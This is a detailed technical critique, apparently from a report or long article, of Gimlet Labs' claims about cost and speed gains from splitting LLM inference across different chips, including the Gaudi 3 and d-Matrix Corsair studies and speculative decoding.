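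- The shares of each task add up to 1, and each share is between 0 and 1.
- Each task's time, minus any lateness that the planner has paid for, is within the deadline.
- The tasks on one type of hardware don't need more of any resource than it has.
- Optionally, the sum of 1 ÷ time over all tasks is at least some required rate.

The deadline constraint is flawed because it applies to each task separately. Ten 100-millisecond tasks run in a row would meet a 120-millisecond limit, even though the user waits one second. The paper's worked example adds up the task times instead.

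Loops are harder to handle because nobody knows in advance whether the voice agent will search once or five times. Asgar and colleagues allow loops if the system limits how many times they repeat, for example by "unrolling" the loop into five copies of the search. The planner would then budget for five searches even if the agent usually stops after one.

### The worked example

The paper applies the method to one request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The example uses two hypothetical devices, one fast and expensive and the other slower and cheaper, with a time limit of 120 milliseconds.

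| Step | Device | Time | Price per token in the paper's table | Price used in its sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Fast | 80 ms | $0.0008 | $0.00008 |
| Prefill | Cheap | 130 ms | $0.00005 | $0.00005 |
| Decode | Fast | 25 ms | $0.0006 | $0.00006 |
| Decode | Cheap | 30 ms | $0.00002 | $0.00002 |
| Moving the KV cache | Fast to cheap | 10 ms | $0.000005 | $0.000005 |

Both prices for the fast device are ten times higher in the table than in the sums. With the prices from the sums, the three options are:

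- **A, everything on the fast device:** 80 + 25 = 105 ms, and $0.08 + $0.03 = $0.11.
- **B, prefill on the fast device and decode on the cheap one:** 80 + 10 + 30 = 120 ms, and $0.08 + $0.005 + $0.01 = $0.095.
- **C, everything on the cheap device:** 130 + 30 = 160 ms, and $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06. The paper gives $0.07, which is an addition error.

Option C misses the limit, so B is the best choice, costing 14% less than A. B is also the best choice at the prices in the table, where it costs $0.815 and A costs $1.10, a saving of 26%. The paper leaves out the fourth combination, prefill on the cheap device and decode on the fast one, but it would take at least 155 milliseconds.

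B still wins despite the errors, but it meets the time limit with no margin. If moving the cache took 11 milliseconds instead of 10, B would miss the limit, leaving A as the only option. Option C is 40 milliseconds late but saves $0.035 compared with B, so the planner would choose C if λ, the price of lateness, were below about $0.0009 per millisecond.

A bigger problem is that the 120-millisecond limit seems to cover only the start of the answer. Writing 500 tokens in 25 milliseconds would mean 20,000 tokens per second for one user, far more than any GPU can deliver, so the 25 and 30 milliseconds make more sense as the time for one token. In that case, the whole request takes about 12.6 seconds with A and 15.1 seconds with B. Choosing B saves the customer 14% but makes the wait 20% longer. That may be fine for a chat, but an agent usually has to wait for the complete answer.

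### Is the problem really convex?

Asgar and colleagues write that assigning steps to chips reduces to a convex optimization problem. In such a problem, any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solver that keeps improving its solution can't get stuck at one that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Even very large convex problems are therefore quick to solve.

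The claim that the problem is convex holds if the planner can split tasks freely and ignores the optional throughput constraint, because all the remaining formulas are linear. But according to the paper, most systems give each task entirely to one type of hardware. Then x, the share of a task given to each type, can only be 0 or 1, so the problem becomes an integer problem and is no longer convex.

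If the limit in the worked example were 130 milliseconds, a solver that allows fractions could send three quarters of the requests through option B and one quarter through option C. The average time would be exactly 130 milliseconds, and the average cost would be about $0.086, less than B alone. But a quarter of the requests would take 160 milliseconds and miss the limit.

The throughput constraint isn't convex, even with fractions. Suppose two tasks must reach a combined rate of 11 per second. Times of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds satisfy the constraint, since 10 + 1 = 11, and so do times of 1,000 and 100. But averaging the two plans gives 550 milliseconds for each task and a combined rate of only 3.6 per second. Adding the rates is also wrong if every request has to pass through both tasks and each task handles one request at a time. In either original plan, the slower task would then limit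 the system to one request per second. Requiring each task to meet the required rate on its own would be both correct and convex.

A third difficulty is that the formulas make the communication delay depend on one task and its hardware, while in the worked example it depends on two tasks. The planner adds the 10 milliseconds only if prefill runs on the fast device *and* decode on the cheap one. To express that, it has to either multiply the two choices, which generally makes the problem non-convex, or add a variable for each pair of devices.

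The method is still useful. Six tasks and seven types of hardware allow only 117,649 possible assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. For larger problems, engineers use solvers for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Mélange* uses this approach, and so does *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025), which looks for the combination of GPUs that finishes a set of work soonest. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (2026) also penalizes delay, much like λ, but adds a hard limit that no saving can override. But the promise in Gimlet's paper that planning stays fast with any number of tasks and chips does not hold.

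### From the plan to running code

The optimization is too slow to repeat for every request, so the paper's design has a slow path and a fast path. On the slow path, a planner monitors the hardware and workloads, solves the assignment problem and moves work between machines. On the fast path, a router sends each incoming request to a machine that already holds the right model and, if possible, the KV cache from earlier in the same task. Reusing the cache is especially useful for agents because their calls often repeat most of the previous text.

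Every accelerator machine also runs a program that executes the work, manages memory and reports measurements to the planner. A cache manager moves caches left unused for a while to slower memory or disks. Data travels between machines over Ethernet with RDMA, which lets one computer write directly into another's memory. The design assumes faster links only within a single chassis of up to eight accelerators.

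Before the planner can assign anything, a compiler has to turn the agent's Python code into a graph. A compiler is software that translates programs into a form that a particular machine can run. Gimlet builds its compiler on MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), an open framework for intermediate languages that aren't tied to the original program or to any one chip. Connecting three programming frameworks directly to six kinds of chip would take 18 translators, but a shared intermediate language reduces that to nine, because each framework and each kind of chip needs only one.

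The paper illustrates this process with a small agent that uses LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The agent has a memory and two tools, a search engine and a calculator.

1. The compiler rewrites the program as a graph of operations such as loading the memory, calling the model and using a tool. The original code leaves many of the dependencies implicit, and the graph spells them out.
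2. It breaks large operations into smaller ones. The model call becomes prefill and decode, and each tool call becomes a lookup and a computation. If the model consists of many "experts", of which only a few process each token, the compiler can show them as separate operations that may run in parallel.
3. It estimates the resources that each operation needs and attaches the estimates to the graph. The planner uses them in its time and cost formulas.
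4. Once the planner has chosen the hardware, the compiler passes each piece to a tool that produces code for that chip, such as Nvidia's TensorRT. It can also fuse neighboring operations, which saves moving data between them.

The last step is only as good as the code available for each chip, and Gimlet also uses AI to write some of it.

Gimlet Labs' *Designing infrastructure for running efficient AI workloads*, from October 2025, describes much the same planner, scheduler and compiler, and adds a "distillation engine" that shrinks a model to fit the customer's application. Distillation could save a lot of money, but the saving would come from running a smaller model, which a customer could also do on ordinary GPUs. An evaluation of Gimlet's product would therefore need to count this saving separately from the gains of mixing chips.

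The paper contains no measurements of the planner, the router or the compiler. Asgar and colleagues wrote that full validation was still under way, and their cost study assumes an unlimited supply of every type of chip. That assumption removes much of the difficulty the planner is meant to handle, since a real operator owns a fixed set of machines and must keep them busy as demand changes.

### The B200 and Gaudi 3 study

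The cost study focuses on the voice agent's language model, because the optimizer put the other steps on CPUs. It covers Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each at 16 and 8 bits per number, and six accelerators: Nvidia's A40, A100, H100 and B200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3. One workload has 512 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, like a reasoning task, and the other has 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens, like a summary. Interactive use must meet the paper's targets of 250 milliseconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one. For offline use, the only aim is to maximize tokens per dollar.

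The best pair overall was the B200 for prefill and the Gaudi 3 for decode, especially at 8 bits. In their October 2025 post, Asgar and colleagues give approximate results, with the output per dollar of a system that uses H100s for both phases set to 1:

| Workload | H100 for both | B200 for both | B200 prefill, Gaudi 3 decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input, short output | 1 | less than 3 | 3 |
| Short input, long output | 1 | about 2.5 | up to 4 |

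Most of the gain over H100s comes from buying newer Nvidia chips, and mixing vendors multiplies that gain by about 1.6 in the better case. The post's headline figure for "common workloads" is a 1.7-fold improvement in total cost of ownership over single-vendor disaggregation, which would cut the cost of a token by 41%. That figure fits the workload with long outputs much better than the other workload.

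In the paper's more surprising result, older H100s paired with Intel's Gaudi 3s often matched or slightly beat a system made only of B200s. If that is right, a company that already owns H100s could add some cheap Gaudi 3s instead of replacing the H100s.

All these figures are estimates from models. Gimlet benchmarked the H100, the B200 and the Gaudi 3, and used the measurements to fit "roofline" models, which estimate a chip's speed from its arithmetic and memory limits. It then calculated how pairs of chips would perform. This is a sensible way to compare many configurations, but it can miss problems that appear only when two vendors' machines serve real traffic together. As evidence for the models, Gimlet wrote in the post that "our roofline models have matched the predicted TCO and performance numbers", but this compares one prediction with another. Gimlet also promised wider benchmarks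 "shortly", including AMD chips and mixture-of-experts models. Its blog listed no such study up to the Series A five months later.

Intel publicized the same number that month at an industry summit, where it showed a rack that used Gaudi 3 chips for decode and B200s for prefill. According to mashdigi's *Intel seeks AI survival, demonstrating a "distributed inference" system combining Gaudi 3*, Intel claimed a 1.7-fold improvement in total cost of ownership over B200s alone. Zuhair, in *Intel Finds a Lifeline For its AI Chips*, instead reported 1.7 times faster prefill on small models and noted that nobody had tested the claim independently. The cost claim is more plausible because B200s handle prefill in both systems. Katti worked at both Intel and Stanford when he co-wrote the paper, so the two companies' claims probably share a source, and Intel's demonstration doesn't confirm Gimlet's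 result.

### Errors in the inputs

The paper lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers and states that all its figures are for dense computation. NVIDIA's datasheet gives 1,979 only "with sparsity", which assumes the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip half the work. The dense figure is half that, about 989. For the B200, the paper uses 2,250, which is the dense figure according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*.

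The H100 therefore looks twice as fast at arithmetic as it should. At the paper's prices, it costs about $13 per TFLOPS, less than the B200's $18, but the correct figure is $25. The error makes the H100 baseline too strong, so the true gain from combining B200s with Gaudi 3s could be larger than the paper found. It also makes the combination of H100 and Gaudi 3 look better than it should, because the H100 does the prefill, so the argument for keeping old H100s is weaker than it appears. The error doesn't affect the comparison between the two B200 systems. How much it matters elsewhere depends on how far Gimlet's benchmarks overrode the datasheet figures.

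The model may have a similar problem at 8 bits. The October post calls the B200 "far and away the winner" on cost-effective computing capacity. Lenovo Press gives the B200's dense 8-bit speed as 4,500 TFLOPS, or $8.90 per TFLOPS. Intel (2025) gives 1,678 TFLOPS for the Gaudi 3 at both 8 and 16 bits, or $7.40 per TFLOPS. The B200 has far more capacity per chip, but it costs less per TFLOPS than the Gaudi 3 only at its rating with sparsity, which comes to $4.40. If the model used that rating, it underestimated the cost of prefill on B200s. Correcting it would add the same cost to both B200 systems and so shrink the relative benefit of changing the decode chip.

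The hourly costs are harder to explain. According to the paper, they cover a four-year loan at 8% interest, plus electricity at $0.40 per kilowatt-hour with every chip running at its maximum rated power. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts, Lenovo Press lists 1,000 for the B200, and Kaplan (2024), in *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator*, gives 900 for an air-cooled Gaudi 3. The last column of this table applies the paper's assumptions to those figures.

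| Chip | Purchase price | Hourly cost in the paper | Price spread over four years, no interest or power | Loan and electricity, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 | $0.60 | $0.71 | $1.12 |
| B200 | $40,000 | $0.83 | $1.14 | $1.74 |
| Gaudi 3 | $12,500 | $0.49 | $0.36 | $0.78 |

The printed hourly costs for the H100, B200 and MI300X are too low to cover the chips' purchase prices over four years (35,040 hours). The Gaudi 3's printed cost covers its price but is still well below the recalculated cost. Correcting all of the costs helps Gimlet's case, because those of the most expensive chips rise by the most dollars. The Gaudi 3's hourly cost goes from 59% of the B200's to 45%.

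The paper leaves out costs that count against mixing chips. It excludes data center fees, one-time engineering and Gimlet's own fee, and it counts only the rated power of the chips themselves. Matching the memory bandwidth of one B200 takes about 2.2 Gaudi 3s, which together draw almost twice as much power and take up more than twice as many places in servers. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the chip's total power draw at roughly 1.7 kilowatts including the equipment around it, and the Gaudi 3s need such equipment too. Somebody also has to write, test and maintain software for a second vendor's chips, an expense that a large operator can spread over many machines but a small one can't.

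### When a second chip saves money

On paper, a Gaudi 3 has 37% of a B200's dense 8-bit arithmetic speed, which limits prefill, and 46% of its memory bandwidth, which limits decode. By those figures, it is the cheaper chip for decode if it costs less than 46% as much as a B200, and for prefill too if it costs less than 37% as much. A mix is therefore the best choice only if a Gaudi 3 costs between 37% and 46% as much as a B200. Below that range, it is cheaper to use Gaudi 3s for everything.

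The paper's prices fall on both sides of that range:

| How one counts the cost | Gaudi 3 cost relative to B200 | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | 31% | Gaudi 3 for both phases |
| Loan and electricity at $0.08 per kWh | 35% | Gaudi 3 for both phases |
| Loan and electricity at $0.40 per kWh | 45% | B200 prefill, Gaudi 3 decode |
| Hourly costs printed in the paper | 59% | B200 for both phases |

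Only the third row supports Gimlet's arrangement, with decode just 3% cheaper on the Gaudi 3 than on the B200. That saving would disappear if a data center charged another $0.20 per hour for each kilowatt of chip power. At 16 bits, the Gaudi 3 is instead relatively better at prefill, because it has 75% of the B200's arithmetic speed. The paper reports a similar result, with the Gaudi 3 as the most cost-effective prefill chip for long inputs.

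This rough calculation ignores the deadlines, which a faster chip meets more easily, and assumes that both chips reach the same fraction of their peak speeds. The second assumption must be wrong if Gimlet's result is right. Even with free electricity, the Gaudi 3 offers only 1.48 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B200, which isn't enough to make a whole system 1.7 times as cost-effective, particularly as the prefill chips stay the same. The Gaudi 3 probably came closer to its peak than the B200 in Gimlet's benchmarks, but that advantage could shrink as Nvidia improves its software.

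Gimlet's headline compares the mix with a system of B200s, the more expensive of the two chips. A better test for buyers would also compare it with a system of Gaudi 3s. Signal65 found, in a report that Intel published, that the Gaudi 3 was between 15% slower and 30% faster than the H100 at running two Llama 3.1 models, with its best results for short inputs and long outputs. At half the H100's price, the Gaudi 3 would produce 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware as the H100, without any mixing. The top of that range is about what Gimlet's model gives for a system of B200s.

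Some other chips may complement Nvidia's better than the Gaudi 3 does. *PDD* (2026) compared accelerators from five vendors, identified only by letter, with a server containing eight H100s. Vendor E's system reached 81% of the H100s' speed in prefill and 210% in decode, a much larger contrast than between the Gaudi 3 and the B200. If it cost the same as the H100 server, a workload that kept one H100 server busy with prefill and another with decode would need the equivalent of 1.71 vendor E servers, or 1.48 servers if H100s handled prefill and vendor E's machines handled decode. The mix would save 26% compared with H100s alone and 14% compared with vendor E alone. That is worthwhile for a large operator, though much less than Gimlet's 41%. Because the vendors are unnamed, readers can't check what the machines would actually cost.

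*PDD* also shows how much a poor choice of chip can slow a step. Vendor D's system ran at 25% of the H100s' speed in prefill but only 3.5% in decode, so it would have to be extremely cheap to be worth using for decode. A planner needs measurements of each chip with each model, and these have to be repeated when the software changes.

The Gaudi 3 has an uncertain future. When Intel showed its Gaudi 3 rack, Zuhair expected the Gaudi line to be phased out within months, and mashdigi suspected that Intel mainly wanted to clear its inventory. Both described the chip's software as immature. A low price may partly reflect these problems. A buyer who spreads the cost over four years, as the paper does, needs the chip to stay useful for that long.

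## How much faster does a second kind of chip make a model?

Gimlet's most detailed evidence on speed comes from a test that followed the Gaudi 3 cost study. In this test, a d-Matrix chip guessed the next tokens and GPUs checked the guesses. Gimlet reported that adding the d-Matrix chip made requests 2 to 10 times faster at the same energy efficiency. Gains near the low end are believable, but they depend on the guesses being right very often, and GPU software has improved a lot since the test. Gimlet's headline claim is about models with more than a trillion parameters, but it has published no data for models that large.

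### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding generates several tokens each time the large model's weights are read. A small draft model generates a few tokens, say five. The large model then processes all five in one pass and computes its own prediction for each position. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own and discards the rest. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. Each round yields at least one token, and the text is as good as if the large model had generated it alone.

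Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, provided it has accepted all the tokens before it. It then accepts the first two tokens with probability a², the first three with probability a³, and so on. For a draft of n tokens, the expected number of accepted tokens is the sum of these probabilities:

accepted tokens = a + a² + ... + aⁿ = a(1 − aⁿ) ÷ (1 − a)

The large model adds one token of its own to that total. In its study with d-Matrix, Gimlet lists an acceptance rate of 92.6% for drafts of 5 tokens and 94.8% for drafts of 20. The formula gives 3.99 and 11.97 accepted tokens, which agrees with the averages of 4 and 12 in Gimlet's table.

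Long drafts are worthwhile only if the acceptance rate is high. At 70%, an average of 1.9 tokens are accepted from a draft of 5 and only 2.3 from a draft of 20, because an early mistake makes every later token useless. The draft model has to write all 20 tokens anyway, usually one at a time. Gimlet moves this work to a chip with faster memory.

### What a faster drafter can gain

Suppose the large model takes 10 ms to check a draft of either length, and drafting takes 2 ms per token on a GPU or 0.2 ms on a faster chip. Without drafts, the large model would write one token every 10 ms, or 100 per second.

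| Acceptance rate | Draft length | Tokens per round | Speed with GPU drafting | Speed with the faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 5 | 5.2 | 258 per second | 470 per second |
| 94% | 20 | 12.1 | 242 per second | 866 per second |
| 70% | 5 | 2.9 | 147 per second | 267 per second |
| 70% | 20 | 3.3 | 67 per second | 238 per second |

At 94%, the GPU does slightly better with short drafts, while the faster chip does much better with long ones. If each system uses the better of the two lengths, the second chip makes the model 3.4 times as fast. At 70%, both systems should use short drafts, and the second chip makes the model only 1.8 times as fast. If drafts can be any length, the speedups are similar, at 3.2 and 1.7 times.

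A comparison with both systems using 20-token drafts would show a 3.6-fold speedup at either acceptance rate. At 70% acceptance, that would be twice the real speedup, because nobody would run the GPU with drafts that long. The faster chip drafts ten times as quickly in this example, but the whole system speeds up by much less because the large model still needs 10 ms per round.

### The Corsair study

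Gimlet published its test on March 11, 2026, in *Low-Latency Inference with Speculative Decoding on d-Matrix Corsair and GPU*. The large model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The draft model had 1.6 billion parameters and ran on two Corsair cards. Together the cards have 4 GB of SRAM, enough to hold the draft model's weights even at two bytes each. Every request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

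Gimlet compared three configurations. The first used only GPUs, with prefill and decode on separate machines and no draft model. The second added the draft model, also on GPUs. The third ran the draft model on the Corsair cards and kept the large model on the GPUs.

In its summary, Gimlet Labs compares the last two of these at equal energy consumption. With the Corsair cards, requests finished 2 to 5 times faster in configurations tuned for fast responses, and up to 10 times faster in those tuned to save energy. In *Gimlet's Cross-Vendor Inference Cloud*, an episode of Sekar and Lyons' podcast, co-founder Natalie Serrino put the gain at about 4 times at a "reasonable point" on the chart. She said an operator could use it to speed up responses or to serve "two or three times as many customers" with the same delay.

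The gain can reach 10, far above anything in the example for a single user, probably because the comparison holds energy constant. To match the Corsair system's tokens per kilowatt, a GPU-only system must put more users in each batch, which slows responses for all of them. The 10 is a fair number for an operator who has to reach that level of efficiency, but GPUs can respond faster if the operator accepts fewer tokens per kilowatt.

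The study combines measured and modeled data, so its curves don't show one system serving real traffic. Gimlet did not name the GPU in the write-up, which makes the baseline hard to check, though its staff later told Sekar and Lyons that the cards sat in a rack with Nvidia B200s and connected directly to them.

The acceptance rates are also high. Code is repetitive and easy to predict, so rates above 90% are realistic for coding but not for most other text. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), which used a different type of drafter for the company's own MiMo model, reports an average accepted length of 6.30 tokens for coding, 5.56 for mathematics and 4.29 for agent tasks, with blocks of 8. By the formula, these lengths imply acceptance rates of roughly 93% to 95% for coding and 81% to 86% for agent tasks, depending on whether they include the large model's own token. At 85%, the second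 chip in the example would make the model 2.2 times as fast instead of 3.4. Gimlet sells mainly to companies that run agents. Many of those are coding agents, but they also plan, call tools and write ordinary prose.

Gimlet's acceptance rates also contradict its statement that longer drafts fare worse. The rate in its table rises from 92.6% to 94.8% as the draft grows from 5 to 20 tokens, although one would expect it to fall as the draft model drifts further from what the large model would have written. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor*, about a different model, reports that drafts of 3, 4 and 5 tokens produced 3.11, 3.37 and 3.45 tokens per round. By the formula, acceptance there fell from 83% to 80% to 77%. One possible explanation for Gimlet's table is that somebody started with whole-number averages, 4 of 5 and 12 of 20 tokens accepted, and calculated the rates from them.

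This matters because the Corsair should gain most on long drafts. A 20-token draft would yield 9.8 accepted tokens instead of 12 if acceptance stayed at 92.6%, and 5.4 if acceptance fell to 85%.

### Who gets credit for the shorter wait

In one of Gimlet's comparisons, the time for a request fell from about 25 seconds to under 2. Two changes produced that fall:

| Configuration | Time per request | Gain over the row above |
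|---|---|---|
| GPUs without drafts | about 25 s | |
| GPUs with the draft model | just under 5 s | more than 5 times |
| GPUs, with the draft model on Corsair | under 2 s | 2.6 times |

About 20 of the roughly 23 seconds saved came from speculative decoding on ordinary GPUs, so a company that doesn't use it yet could get most of the improvement without buying a new chip. For a company that already uses it, the relevant number is 2.6. That is still a large gain, and an agent making 40 such calls in a row would finish about two minutes sooner.

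d-Matrix has used the larger number. The day after the study came out, d-Matrix (2026) announced that Gimlet would add Corsair cards to its cloud and promised tenfold improvements in both latency and throughput per watt over GPUs alone. The 10 was the top of Gimlet's range for speed, and Serrino's figure for extra customers was 2 or 3. The two companies planned to offer the combined system to selected customers in the second half of 2026.

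When d-Matrix announced full production of the card in June, it cited the whole fall from 24 seconds to under 2 as a finding of "independent testing by Gimlet Labs". The testing was not independent, since the seven authors Gimlet lists for the study include three Gimlet founders and Bhoja, d-Matrix's chief technology officer. Gimlet was also preparing to sell access to the cards. The trade publication Converge Digest repeated the claim that the test was independent.

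The June release is also misleading about how the chips divide the work. d-Matrix describes GPUs handling prefill and Corsair cards handling decode, but in the test it cites as evidence, the cards ran only the small draft model, and GPUs still did the large model's share of decode. A 120-billion-parameter model would need dozens of Corsair cards to fit in SRAM, so good results with a 1.6-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for running all of decode on the cards.

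### What GPUs can do alone

In the months after the Corsair study, several teams made GPUs much faster at serving individual users, partly by changing how the draft model works.

DFlash, a method from researchers at UC San Diego, removes the step that Gimlet had moved to another chip. Its draft model writes a block of tokens in one pass instead of one at a time, so a longer draft takes little extra time. NVIDIA tested it on gpt-oss-120b, the model from Gimlet's study, using a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. When each user received 500 to 600 tokens per second, the server produced more than 15 times as many total tokens with DFlash as it did without drafts.

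The 15-fold throughput figure is as easy to misread as d-Matrix's 10. With the same number of users in both systems, DFlash made coding answers only 2.6 times as fast, and the average over six kinds of text was 2.3. EAGLE-3, an older drafting method, reached 1.8 on coding and 1.7 on average. The throughput figure is so much larger because a GPU's total output drops steeply when each user needs high speed. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. When ordinary decoding can barely reach the required speed, even a modest speedup lets the system serve many more users.

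These results also raise doubts about whether Gimlet's GPU baseline is typical. Gimlet found that drafting on GPUs cut request time by a factor of more than 5, at equal energy. Red Hat (2026) used EAGLE-3 on the same large model and found that it helped with up to 200 simultaneous requests, but cut costs by only 19%. The tests measure different things, so both can be right, but a buyer can't count on a fivefold speedup from switching on speculative decoding.

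LMSYS, the group behind the inference program SGLang, sped up Ling-3.0-flash, a model with about 250 GB of 16-bit weights, on four Blackwell GPUs. With almost the same input and output lengths as in Gimlet's study, single-user speed rose from 288 to 606 tokens per second, and then to 1,120. The 288 figure already included speculative decoding. At first the GPUs were busy for only about two thirds of each step, largely because the CPU kept waiting for them before it prepared more work. Removing that wait and streamlining many small operations raised the speed to 606 tokens per second.

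A better draft model gave most of the second speed gain by raising the tokens produced per round from 3.25 to 9.95. LMSYS warns that this figure could be different for real requests, because its test used synthetic random text. It also measured all of these speeds with one user at a time, the most expensive way to run a server.

Xiaomi's result is the closest to Gimlet's headline claim because MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a trillion parameters. In June 2026, Xiaomi served the model at more than 1,000 tokens per second on one standard server with eight GPUs. Xiaomi stored most of the weights in 4 bits, used DFlash to draft tokens, and ran the model on TileRT, software that keeps one program running on the GPU instead of starting thousands of small ones. The service was about ten times as fast as the ordinary version, at three times the price. Xiaomi offered it for only two weeks, and only to approved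 applicants, citing a shortage of fast capacity, so the low price may not have covered the cost.

SemiAnalysis has tested TileRT itself, though with a different model, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. With 8-bit weights and requests as long as Gimlet's, a server with eight B200s gave one user 340 tokens per second. The best earlier result in SemiAnalysis's data was 181, from a larger Nvidia system using 4-bit weights. But TileRT could handle only one request per server at a time. Counting input tokens, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a conventional system that gave each user 154 tokens per second processed about 240.

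The same analysis suggests that GPU software still has room to improve. Reading GLM-5's active weights at 4 bits takes so little time that eight B200s could in theory generate about 3,000 tokens per second for one user, even without drafts. They fall far short of that because starting, synchronizing and finishing many small operations causes delays that faster memory alone would not remove.

| Model | GPUs | Tokens per second for one user | How the system was working |
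|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 Blackwell Ultra | 500–600 | Several users at a time, coding text |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 4 Blackwell | 1,120 | One user, synthetic text |
| GLM-5 | 8 B200 | 340 | One user, 8-bit weights |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 8, type not named | over 1,000 | Limited trial, 4-bit weights for most of the model |

Gimlet's best request took under 2 seconds for about 1,000 tokens, or over 500 tokens per second. GPUs alone can now reach that speed on the same model. The Corsair might still use less energy at that speed, but NVIDIA and Gimlet do not report energy in a way that would show whether it does.

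### What remains for the second chip

Suppose the GPU in the worked example drafts a block of 20 tokens in the 2 ms it previously needed for one. At 94% acceptance, it would reach about 1,010 tokens per second, more than the 866 that the faster chip reaches by drafting one token at a time. If the faster chip also drafted in blocks, a round would take 10.2 ms, compared with 12 ms on the GPU alone, so adding that chip would increase speed by only 18%, whatever the acceptance rate.

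This leaves out some things in the Corsair's favor. Block drafting does more arithmetic, and a GPU that serves many users has less spare capacity for it. Checking long drafts for a large batch also takes longer than checking one draft, and moving the draft model elsewhere frees the GPU to do that checking. Even so, Gimlet's March result depended on drafting being slow on GPUs, and it is no longer as slow. Gimlet would need to repeat the comparison with DFlash in the baseline to show how much of the 2.6x speedup remains.

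A fast-memory chip can increase speed more by taking over decode itself. In May 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. According to VentureBeat (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-best cloud, which used GPUs, implying a GPU speed of about 146 tokens per second. The test is outside evidence that such chips can be several times faster than GPUs on very large models, but Cerebras supplied a private endpoint for it, so the number of other users the system was serving is unknown.

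The lead may have narrowed. Crusoe, a cloud provider known mainly for renting out GPUs, has since reported more than 430 tokens per second on the same model after tuning its software and training a better draft model. If Crusoe used GPUs, the Cerebras result is about 2.3 times as fast as this newer GPU result. The Xiaomi result would close the gap entirely, but it used a different model and stored most of the weights in fewer bits.

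Comparing different models can also overstate a chip's benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras, which *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes as 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of that difference comes from the models and how their owners serve them. Isolating the hardware's effect would require comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's speed on Cerebras with its speed on GPUs.

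None of these tests of Cerebras hardware involved a mix of chips. The best published measurement of a mix comes from Talpade (2026), *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference*. In November, Cerebras moved prefill for its public gpt-oss-120b service to AMD GPUs and kept decode on its own chips. Throughput per megawatt rose fivefold, with no loss of speed for users. Because the service had real customers, this is stronger evidence than a modeled result. But the baseline was Cerebras hardware alone, so the test shows that a Cerebras owner should add GPUs, not whether a GPU owner should add Cerebras chips. Cerebras, which sells the chips, also made only one before-and-after comparison, on a single afternoon.

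Nvidia evidently sees some value in a second kind of chip, since it now sells one, the Groq 3 LPX, and lists drafting for a large model that runs on GPUs among its uses. It would have less reason to build such a chip if better GPU software could do the same work. But SemiAnalysis points out that an operator can switch GPUs between fast and cheap service within hours, while a special-purpose chip sits idle if demand for speed is lower than expected. The second chip therefore has to be much faster than tuned GPUs, and stay busy, to be worth its price.

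### The claim of 3 to 10 times

Gimlet's best-known claim, made in March, is a speedup of 3 to 10 times. It is broader than the Corsair study because it extends to models of more than a trillion parameters. One version of the claim held both cost and power constant, and the other held only power constant.

The wording changed again with the September funding round. In their announcement, Asgar and colleagues give a speedup of 3 to 10 times in a chart caption and 5 to 10 times in the text, for the same power. Customers can instead keep the speed constant and get a similar gain in throughput, they write. In its press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) claims "up to 10X gains in throughput and interactivity", which omits the lower end of the range and sounds as if customers get both benefits rather than a choice between them. Raghuram and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz write that the system already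 delivers gains of up to 10 times on frontier models at equal power.

Gimlet has published no data behind any of these versions, and no one outside the company appears to have replicated them. The September announcements still omit the details missing in March, such as the models tested and the GPUs in the baseline. The chart with the September caption illustrates the tradeoff between speed and throughput but does not identify a test that a reader could repeat. Some secrecy is understandable, since a frontier lab is unlikely to let a supplier publish the performance of an unreleased model. But Gimlet or an outside benchmarking firm could run the same test on Kimi or another open model of that size.

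The Corsair study cannot fill the gap. Its model is about a tenth of the size, and the difference in work per token is similar. Both gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion and GLM-5 roughly 42 billion. A draft model of 1.6 billion parameters is almost a third the size of what gpt-oss-120b uses per token, so drafting takes up a large part of the time. With a much larger main model, drafting takes up a smaller part. If checking took 40 ms instead of 10 in the worked example, the second chip would make the model 1.8 times as fast at 94% acceptance, instead of 3.4. A larger draft model would restore some of the lost speedup, but would need more Corsair cards.

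Gimlet's test also used short inputs. The median input in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which is built from real sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, is 140,000 tokens, about 17 times as long.

Gimlet may well be using a different method for its largest customers. Asgar and colleagues write that splitting prefill from decode gives the lowest latency, while drafting on a separate chip gives a smaller speedup but higher throughput. With Cerebras, Gimlet is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*). If the 3 to 10 times speedup comes from such a system, the Corsair study is not evidence for it.

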